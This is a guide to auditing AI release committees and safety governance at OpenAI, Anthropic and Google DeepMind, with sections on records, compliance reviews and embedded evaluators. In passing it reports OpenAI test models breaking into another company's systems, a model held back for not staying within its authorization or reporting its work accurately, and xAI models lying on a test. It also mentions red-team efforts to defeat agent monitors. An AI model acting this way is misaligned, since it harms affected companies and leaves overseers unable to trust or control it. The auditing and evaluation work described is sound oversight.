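# Auditing the internal deliberations of AI safety boards and release committees

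## Who decides on AI releases and what evidence the decision leaves

Companies that build the most capable AI models have to judge, several times in the life of each model, whether it is safe enough for more training, use by their own staff, or sale to the public. Some have given part of that judgment to a safety committee, which here means any internal body that makes, advises on or oversees these decisions, whatever its official name. Auditing such a committee's deliberations means finding out what its members considered, who objected, and why they reached their conclusions. A release decision is a decision to let a model move to a wider stage of use, including use within the company. The auditor, who may work for the company or come from outside, starts by establishing who had the power to make that decision and what evidence it left in documents, computer systems and people's memories.

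### One decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, customers use it. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

An older document, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, sets out the powers behind that review. The company's Astra model is a useful example because part of its history is public. OpenAI first thought that Astra might reach "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the framework's highest level, and ran more tests. By September 1, 2026, the date of OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra did reach that level because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security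 flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Under the framework, results like these go into a Capabilities Report, and evidence that protections work goes into a Safeguards Report. Accounts differ on who did this work in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, along with the company's reply that the team remains.

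Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. For a Critical model, the SAG considers safeguards earlier, because OpenAI also requires them during development. The company's leadership appoints the members to one-year terms and also appoints the chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation that looks unanimous on paper may be the chair's ruling on a split panel.

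The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the SAG's participation; the framework specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster". Since May 2026, this step should also produce another document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to recording why it finds a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

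The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the executives. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Sources describe its powers differently. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a launch until safety concerns are addressed. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), drawing on the agreements behind OpenAI's corporate restructuring, adds that the committee can require measures to reduce risk. On paper, at least, the executives make the decision and the committee can step in, so a release can go ahead without a committee vote. *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*, a report on a new appointment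 by the Italian site TecnoAndroid, therefore overstates the committee's role by saying that it approves or rejects each new system. The appointee, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes the role more mildly in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), as "overseeing risk management".

Two warnings apply to anyone who wants to use this as a map. In the November post, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, so an outsider cannot assume that either body discussed a particular model. And the rules move. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was on its way, after OpenAI models in a test had broken into another company's systems. An auditor has to establish which version was in force on the day of the decision.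 (Older decisions may predate all of this and belong to the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI once shared with Microsoft.)

### The same decision at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, two people decide on releases. Under version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, company experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The draft and the colleagues' comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow.

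They then share the decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after it has been made. Their approval is needed only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role, meaning that the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk that other developers' models pose anyway.

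Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. An auditor examining one release may therefore find no report for it, and will have to look for the officer's approval or the shorter analysis that the company must produce when it releases a significantly more capable model. If the company starts using a risky new model internally between two reports, it explains that decision in the next one, possibly months later.

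Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026), a Launch Review forum approves model releases, complemented by an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates projects against the company's principles and advises the teams, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg.

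It is harder to say how these bodies fit together. In a February post, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that a model with dangerous capabilities reaches general release only if "the appropriate corporate governance body" approves the argument for its safety, but did not name the body. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended such reviews to some large internal deployments. The current rules are in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the first version with a section on governance. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

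| Company | Body | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advises; leadership can act without it |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Decides |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Oversees; can delay a release and require mitigations |
| OpenAI | Full board | Can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide |
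| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the decision; approve only when marginal risk plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Decides |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Advises |

These three are not unusually vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that most don't make clear who holds the final decision or a veto. On risk governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%, with a median of 20%. The scores are for earlier versions of the frameworks, and they measure what a company has written down, so a firm with a strict review meeting but a terse policy would score badly. A large part of the auditor's job is to find out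 whether a company's practice is better or worse than its written policy.

### What each step leaves behind

Every step produces some documents on purpose and others by accident.

| Step | Made on purpose | Made in passing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Scorecards of test results, capability reports, safety cases | Test logs, chat messages among the testers |
| Recommendation | Papers sent in advance, minutes, the written recommendation | Calendar entries, comments on drafts |
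| Executive decision | Decision memo, justification for accepting the risk | Emails, log entries showing when staff or customers gained access |
| Board oversight | Briefing papers, board minutes, requests for information | Calendar entries, messages about what to put in the briefing |

To these one has to add the memories of the people who were there, at every step.

The documents in the middle column usually give the reasons for a decision, and people write them knowing that somebody may check them. The traces in the right column seldom explain anything, but nobody composed them for an auditor. A calendar can show that the panel met for twenty minutes, an email that its papers went out an hour before, and a system log that the model was already live when the approval came. An auditor needs other sources to learn what anyone said in the meeting.

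Logs are useful as evidence only if nobody can edit them afterwards. OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of what its AI agents do during training in write-once storage, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A company could store its committee papers the same way.

A safety case is the document that comes closest to holding the whole argument in one place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer typically prepares it before a major decision, and an independent third party reviews it before it goes to the decision-makers. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that the argument must be defensible, meaning that others should be able to challenge it.

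OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". An auditor who asks an AI company for its safety case may therefore receive a document with that title that falls well short of what a nuclear regulator would expect.

People outside the committee can also see some of this evidence. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. Anthropic shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 staff. If the official file is incomplete, other people may well have seen what is missing.

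### Contemporaneous records and later accounts

For an auditor, the most important distinction in this material is between contemporaneous records and later accounts. A contemporaneous record is a document, message or log made during the deliberation or within days of it. A later account is what a participant says afterwards in an interview, deposition or memoir, or to the press. Unlike someone writing a message during the meeting, a participant interviewed a year later knows how the release turned out. That participant has probably also told the story a few times, and may have a job, a lawsuit or a reputation that depends on it.

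Minutes and participants' accounts can each be wrong or incomplete, for different reasons. Minutes can leave out the only argument that mattered, and a participant may be the only source for it. An auditor therefore needs to know whether each finding rests on the minutes or on a participant's account.

Whether a document is a contemporaneous record or a later account depends on the question it is used to answer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter the three safety researchers sent to the SSC and the SAG in October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them. It is close to a contemporaneous record of how they saw their dismissal. But it is a later account of how freely staff had been able to raise safety concerns over the preceding year or more, written by people with an obvious stake in the matter. That is a reason to look for messages from the time, but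 it doesn't justify disbelieving the researchers.

### Why the system card is not enough

Outsiders usually start from the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. It reports on the model. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has headings such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions), hallucinations and health. When a card includes a judgment, it gives only the result. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes the card for two later models, which states that "we determined" that both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That sentence does not identify who "we" were or record whether anyone disagreed.

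The companies promise to publish more than test results. OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major deployment decisions, though sometimes in redacted or summarized form. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic's Risk Reports go beyond system cards because they give the company's reasons for continuing. But the side that prevailed writes the published case for a decision, and it need not include the objections that lost. At Anthropic, those objections would most likely be in the internal comments, which go to the board and the trust, but the company is required to publish only the report.

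A decision not to release can leave the public with even less evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on reporting its work to the user. That reason is fairly specific, but it does not show whether the SAG recommended the delay, whether an executive overruled a colleague, or whether the SSC had to ask.

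### Who audits, and what they want to know

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who report to the board and check whether the company's controls work. A control is any testable step meant to prevent or catch an error. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest that internal auditors could examine safety committees, release gates and the power to override them, among other things. The auditors could use evidence such as organization charts, internal reports, staff interviews and system logs. Few AI developers seem to have this kind of internal audit. In the review by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

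A third party hired to conduct a review examines only what its contract covers, which may be narrow. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review, so the reviewer can report whether the right two people signed off, but not whether their decision was correct. Anthropic also asks outside experts to comment on some of its Risk Reports, and they have a broader scope that includes the strength of the reasoning.

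Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a time, with access close to that of employees, or at least more than other outsiders get. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says that Apollo is sending six people for four months to test claims about models, including the claim that they have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in September are also about models. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists their subjects as safety cases, safeguards, capabilities and misalignment incidents. An evaluator who checks a safety case will learn a good deal about the evidence the committee had, but may learn nothing about how the committee interpreted it.

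Regulators mostly want to know whether the company followed its published commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation of its own framework. In Europe, OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks, so there is a second set of board papers to request.

Litigants want to prove who knew what, and when, and one chat message that contradicts a public statement may help them more than the full minutes. Journalists want to know what happened and who fought over it, and they often hear of it first. The Wall Street Journal, for example, was first with the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. But journalists can rarely compel anyone to hand over documents, so they depend on what people choose to leak or are willing to remember.

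## Choosing the questions and the standard

It is better for auditors to settle their questions before requesting anything. If they ask only what happened in a safety committee, they will collect many documents without knowing what they need to prove. Five questions are worth separating because each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
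| Did the required review take place before the decision? | Dated papers, calendar entries, logs of when staff or customers gained access | The real decision may come before the formal one |
| Did the committee have the relevant evidence? | The papers members received, set beside the test results and warnings that existed in the company that day | The auditor has to find out what is missing |
| Did the committee hear dissent and answer it? | Comments on drafts, messages, interviews, written replies, changes to the plan | Silence can mean agreement or caution |
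| Are the recorded reasons the real ones? | Earlier drafts, messages from before the decision, the committee's treatment of similar cases | Motives leave few traces |
| Was the conclusion reasonable? | The evidence available at the time, a standard for acceptable risk, experts able to apply it | Experts disagree, and everyone now knows the outcome |

Timing is usually the easiest question to settle, and sometimes two timestamps are enough. But the auditor has to work out when the decision was actually made. If executives promise a customer on Monday that a model will launch on Friday, a committee meeting on Wednesday takes place before the launch but may come after the decision.

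To learn what evidence the committee should have had, the auditor has to ask the teams that ran the tests what they knew on the day of the meeting. Dissent is even harder to uncover, because employees who kept quiet then may also hold back from the auditor.

The hardest factual question is probably whether the recorded reasons are the real ones. Suppose the minutes list low test scores as the reason for an approval, but a week earlier someone complained in a message that the launch date could not slip. Both the scores and the deadline may have influenced the members. An auditor can show that an argument first appeared after executives had set the date, or that the same panel rejected the same argument for another model. Such findings cast doubt on the recorded reason but seldom prove that anyone was insincere.

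The answer to one question also affects how to interpret the others. If the review came after the decision, the recorded reasons are a defense of that decision. If the committee never saw a crucial test result, it may have reached a sound conclusion by luck.

Audit questions also differ in cost. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheaper than model audits because established methods carry over and need little specialized technical equipment. That is true of checking when a panel met, but judging whether its decision was right takes the same scarce AI safety specialists who make model audits expensive.

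### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review checks whether the company followed its own safety framework or a legal rule. An adequacy review checks whether the framework and the decision were good enough for the risk. The question about timing is a matter of compliance, and the question about reasonableness is a matter of adequacy. The questions about evidence and dissent can fall under either, depending on what the company has promised. For instance, OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the group's decision and its reasoning, so a missing record is a breach. If a company has made no promise about dissenting views, only an adequacy reviewer can object when the record omits them.

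A case from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, shows how far compliance and adequacy can diverge. In its August 2025 framework, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. A compliance reviewer would question the coding model and pass Grok 4.1 Thinking, while an adequacy reviewer would ask why a model that lies 49% of the time on this test is fit for release.

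Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argues that auditing achieves little when the standards have little substance. Her example is Anthropic, which has both a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy and a less detailed document written for California law. She expects an auditor would find Anthropic compliant with the less detailed one because, she says, the company designed it to be easy to pass. That is a campaigner's account of Anthropic's motives, but there is a practical problem because "the company's safety framework" can mean either document.

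OpenAI also has two frameworks. Its Governance Framework is the one that counts under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Because a company can follow one of its frameworks while breaking the other, an auditor should name the document and version in the first line of the audit plan.

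### Three ways to assess compliance

Safety frameworks consist largely of general commitments, so a reviewer needs a way to turn them into things to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this.

Grading compliance with the framework as written takes the least work. The reviewer takes each commitment, such as seeking feedback on a capabilities report, and marks it as met, partly met or not met. Outsiders can follow the result easily because each mark corresponds to a commitment in the published text. But two competent reviewers may grade the same vague commitment differently.

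A control framework breaks each commitment into objectives, and each objective into testable controls. The company, or a firm it hires, identifies or designs the controls before the review, and the reviewer tests a random set for each objective. In a mock example by Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a safety case should remain accurate after deployment. The controls include two designated monitors, a quarterly threat review and a check-in meeting after every release, each with a yes-or-no box. This costs more, and rigid controls can slow a company's response to new risks. The boxes are also a weakness, because a company could hold every meeting, tick "yes" throughout and still have an inaccurate safety case.

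A reviewer using a process maturity framework grades how well developed a process is, typically on five levels from "reactive" to "optimized". For example, a company might promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, it does little or no forecasting. At the middle level, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently by a fully described method and uses the results in management decisions. At the highest level, its forecasts are as good as those of the best human forecasters. These grades are useful to a board that wants to see improvement over several years. They are less useful for judging a single disputed release, because a company with a mature process can still make a bad decision.

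Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the text as written in a minimal review and using a control framework in anything more ambitious. A control framework also seems the best choice for auditing deliberations, as long as the auditor tests what people did at each step, not just whether the step took place.

### What a signature proves

Financial auditors often face this difficulty because many companies rely on management review controls. For example, a manager compares the month's revenue with the forecast, looks into any large difference and signs the page. The auditor then has to decide whether the review works, and the signature is the most convenient evidence.

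The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), its staff warned that a manager's sign-off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is an effective control. The signature looks the same whether or not the manager read the file. The PCAOB had earlier inspected 309 audits and found that in 46 of them the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the client's internal controls. Inspectors often cited poor testing of management reviews among the failings.

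The staff's worked example is a business with four branches. Every month, each branch's controller compares expenses with the forecast and the previous year, investigates differences above a threshold set by the chief financial officer (CFO), and discusses them with the CFO. To test this review, the auditor obtains the figures the controller used, repeats the analysis for selected months, and checks whether it shows the same differences the controller found. The auditor also observes some of the meetings or reads their summaries, inspects what the CFO saw, and checks whether anyone made corrections.

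A safety committee's approval is a review of the same kind, so the auditor has to find out what the members looked at. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the coding model, released in February 2026, scored 90% on a test of exploiting flaws in web applications. It also discloses that the company ran only 34 of the test's 40 challenges because of technical problems. An auditor would check whether the committee's papers included that caveat and whether the 90% matches the logs. Similarly, PCAOB staff say that when a reviewer relies on a computer-generated report, auditors must also test the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness.

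The auditor next identifies the trigger, meaning what would have made a member ask a question. In accounting, a review is less precise if the manager investigates only very large differences, or looks at company totals instead of individual branches. Similarly, a safety panel that sees only one overall rating cannot spot an odd result in a single test. OpenAI had set thresholds on three cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so the company treated it as having "High" capability, the level below Critical. An auditor can check a trigger like that by comparing the scores with the thresholds.

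Finally, the auditor traces how members resolved the queries. Not For Private Gain recounts that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had often asked for more data before a final review. The auditor can start with requests like these and check what was asked for, what the reply was, and whether the committee accepted it. If a committee has approved ten models without any queries, its papers may have been excellent, but the auditor should still read them and list the questions an attentive member would have asked.

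A harmless release does not prove that the committee did its job. In accounting, PCAOB staff likewise say that an auditor must test a control directly and cannot infer that it works because no errors turned up. The comparison with accounting is limited, though, because a branch controller can check figures against a forecast. The staff caution that such checks may be too imprecise for complex or unpredictable accounts, and nearly everything a safety committee reviews is complex and unpredictable. Repeating the committee's analysis will therefore reveal questions it should have asked, but only rarely a correct answer it missed.

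### One clause as five controls

In its Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to record why it accepts a model's risks and when that justification "may no longer hold". Recommendations from the SAG and external experts are to inform this record "as available and appropriate". An auditor could turn this clause into five controls.

| Control | Evidence | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A named executive approves the written justification before the model moves to its next stage of use | Version history, time of approval, access logs | Users at that stage gained access before the approval |
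| The justification covers all four of OpenAI's risk categories (cyberattack, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, loss of control) and states the remaining risk | The justification, set beside the test logs | A category is missing, or a figure does not match the logs |
| The justification lists observable conditions that would undo it, and a named person watches for each | The list, monitoring records, any decision to reopen the case | No observation could meet a condition, or one came true and nobody reopened the case |
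| The SAG's recommendation reaches the executive before approval, and the justification answers each reservation | The recommendation, the message that carried it, comments on drafts | The recommendation came too late, or a reservation has no answer |
| External experts comment, or the company records why it did not ask them | Experts' opinions, correspondence, the written reason | The file holds neither an opinion nor a reason |

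Some of this goes beyond OpenAI's wording. The clause sets no deadline and names no approver, so a justification written a week after launch might comply with the text but fail the control on timing. The written reason for not consulting experts is also an addition. The auditor should mark such additions, and ideally agree them with the company beforehand, to avoid accusing it of breaking a promise it never made.

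The control on conditions takes the most judgment. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI listed the possible discovery of a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, among the remaining risks. A person can watch for a condition like "An outsider publishes a universal jailbreak and our monitoring misses it", but "Significant new information emerges" is too loose to test. A reviewer who only checks that the document has a section on conditions would pass both.

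### When the wording has two readings

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a dispute over what OpenAI had promised. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a table of risks and the safeguards they require. For High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the neighboring risk column describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A model with both abilities might get around OpenAI's own monitoring.

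The Midas Project argues that High cybersecurity capability alone makes the safeguards necessary, so OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by classifying the model as High without putting them in place. OpenAI argues that the safeguards are necessary only when a model also has long-range autonomy. In the system card, it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

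On the wording alone, the Midas Project has the better case. The safeguards column lists the requirement without qualification, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". But OpenAI's reading fits the apparent purpose, since the table ties the danger from a misaligned model to autonomy. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy is no clearer. There, OpenAI calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category. Read literally, that would cover earlier GPT-5 models too, because OpenAI already treated them as High on biology, but if the rule is meant only for autonomous models, it supports the company.

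The choice of reading changes what an auditor must look for. Under the Midas Project's reading, much of the evidence is already public. OpenAI wrote in the card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. The auditor would still need to find out how widely staff used the model and what other protections existed.

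Under OpenAI's reading, the case depends on the model's autonomy, and the company acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So the financial auditor's questions apply to the SAG's confirmation. Which proxy results did the members see, what score would have changed their minds, and did anybody raise a doubt? If no score would have changed their minds, the confirmation is little evidence about the model's autonomy.

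The auditor can also check when OpenAI adopted this interpretation, though the date would not change what the published text required. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. If SAG papers from before the model's cybersecurity tests already treat autonomy as a condition, that supports OpenAI's account of what it had always meant. If the condition first appears after the model passed the thresholds, the auditor has reason to ask whether the launch influenced the interpretation.

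Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such disputes before a model ships. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguard in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The break-in is a good argument for having the safeguard, but it cannot show what the words meant in February.

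Turning the clause into controls can hide this kind of problem, because whoever writes the controls also chooses how to read the clause. If OpenAI had written a control for this clause, it would presumably have included the autonomy condition, and a reviewer testing that control could have reported full compliance without mentioning any dispute. It is safer to write down both readings before examining the evidence, test each, and report both results. Homewood and colleagues also note that a reviewer may declare the information insufficient to determine compliance. They suggest requiring reviewers to point out every commitment that needs a more precise definition, which would let the company fix the wording before its next release.

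## Getting access to records and people

An auditor testing either reading of OpenAI's promise would need to see the records of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and talk to its members. Internal auditors' access depends on their charter, the document in which the board sets out their powers. A typical charter gives them unrestricted access to records and staff, and they can go to the board if an executive refuses. Outsiders have to rely on the company's consent, a statute or a court. Consent is usually the quickest way in, but the company sets the limits. A court can force a company to hand over old emails it wouldn't volunteer, though usually only to the parties in a lawsuit and sometimes years after the model's release.

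### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

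Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers, but Clubic reports that it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when they really matter.

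An auditor of deliberations can mostly do without customer data and model architecture. The exclusion for privileged information is more serious, because lawyers often take part in release decisions, and the company's own lawyers initially decide what is privileged.

The comparison with risk assessors also implies a limit on METR's access. Risk assessors work on Anthropic's Risk Reports, so METR can presumably read the drafts and the comments on them. But a private exchange between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the two people who decide, may be as closed to METR as to most employees.

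METR's access has varied by project. For a review in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks on site in March 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published five days after the October announcement, did not benefit from the new terms and was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anyone who cites "METR's review of Anthropic" as evidence should check what access METR had for that review.

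METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report from the high-access work, is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and is not about how anyone decided on a release. It shows that the team had access to very sensitive evidence, much of which Anthropic then redacted.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only organization in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and is reviewing one Risk Report chapter. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that embedded evaluators can watch how an AI developer makes decisions about building and releasing models, and can talk to staff directly. This is close to an audit of deliberations, but it describes the role in general. A month later, Reuters reported that Anthropic's partnerships other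 than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, are narrower. OpenAI gives each of the four organizations the access it needs to assess its own subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list of what assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and talks with the responsible researchers. Committee papers are not on the list, but it begins with "including", so it may be incomplete.

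| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Apollo Research: whether models subvert safeguards. METR: the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: alignment tests. Goodfire: the inner workings of models in training |
| Records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can open, apart from the exclusions | Selected models, data, test results and technical documents |
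| Internal chat | Probably, if the risk assessors' tools include it | None, according to an outside researcher |
| Staff conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
| Release decisions | Could fall under company practices | Planned for a second Transluce assessment in early 2027 |

The best-known terms are those for Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for its team. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and it selects the staff Apollo may question, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the Apollo team, the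 team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as NPR reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the list.

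These limits hamper an audit of deliberations more than the work the four organizations agreed to do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's tests capture behavior such as deception, and most of the evidence for that is in the tests. To find out who objected to a release, an auditor needs to read chat messages and meet employees whom management would not have picked. An engineer who raised a concern in Slack and got no answer may not appear in any official document. If the assessor has to inform OpenAI before speaking to that engineer, the conversation may never happen.

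Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The nearest thing to such a check is the follow-on project that OpenAI and Transluce plan to run for about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. That information may only describe the process, without including documents from a particular decision.

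An auditor's access depends heavily on its contract. METR has a broad remit and a risk assessor's tools at Anthropic, but at OpenAI it may set its own priorities only within one training run. Earlier, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had six days on site at OpenAI and could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised them much more.

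### Asking for a committee's evidence

Charnock and colleagues divide the access an embedded evaluator might need into infrastructure, personnel and documents. They focus on risks from AI systems that companies use internally, so their examples are mostly technical. The last column of this table contains examples adapted to a safety committee.

| Access | Examples in Charnock and colleagues | For a safety committee |
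|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Monitoring systems, isolated test environments, training environments, internal models | Read-only access to calendars, version histories, the approval system and release logs |
| Personnel | Interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings, messaging channels | Interviews with members and with the staff who wrote their papers, a seat at meetings, the committee's chat channels |
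| Documents | Test results, logs of AI agents' actions, incident reports | Papers, drafts with comments, minutes, recommendations, decision memos |

Access to infrastructure is useful even for an audit of what people said to each other, because it lets the auditor search. If the company exports a folder of documents, the auditor sees only what somebody selected. With read-only access to the document system, the auditor can look for the draft before the final one, or for a paper that never reached the agenda.

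A questionnaire puts the same questions to every board or committee member, but the legal department may help with the answers. An interviewer can follow up on a vague reply. An auditor who sits in on a meeting hears the argument directly, without relying on anyone's memory, but this works only for future decisions, and members may speak differently with an outsider in the room.

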